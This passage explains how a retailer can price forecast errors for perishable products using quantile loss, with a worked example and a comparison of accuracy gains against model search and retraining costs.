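For a product that the retailer orders daily and cannot keep overnight, the quantile loss gives the cost of errors directly. Let $u$ be the cost of each unit it runs short and $o$ the cost of each unit left over. The order with the lowest expected cost is the quantile of demand at level

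$$\tau = \frac{u}{u+o},$$

and the cost of a forecasting error is $(u+o)$ times the quantile loss at that level.

If a missed sale costs a retailer $9 and a leftover unit costs $1, the retailer should order the 90% quantile of demand. If it orders 20 units and customers want 23, the quantile loss is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ and the cost is $10 \times 2.7 = \$27$, the same as three missed sales at $9 each.

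If such errors cost an average of five cents per product per day, they cost $5,000 a day across 100,000 products. A network that lowers the quantile loss by 1% saves $50 a day and recovers the $600 cost of its search in 12 days instead of 88 months. Weekly retraining costs about $39 a month more than monthly retraining, so it pays for itself if it lowers the loss by 0.03%.

With these figures, differences in accuracy matter far more than differences in computing cost. The retailer could reasonably choose between ETS, a network and a pretrained forecaster on accuracy alone, provided the difference in accuracy is real.

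Petropoulos and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy don't always improve operations. If a product arrives in cases of 12, forecasts of 14 and 20 units both lead to an order of two cases. When stock keeps for months, a single day's error also costs much less than the formula implies.

The retailer can estimate what switching models would have saved by replaying its ordering rules over several past months with each model's forecasts. The net saving is the reduction in the total cost of shortages and leftovers minus the increase in lifecycle cost.
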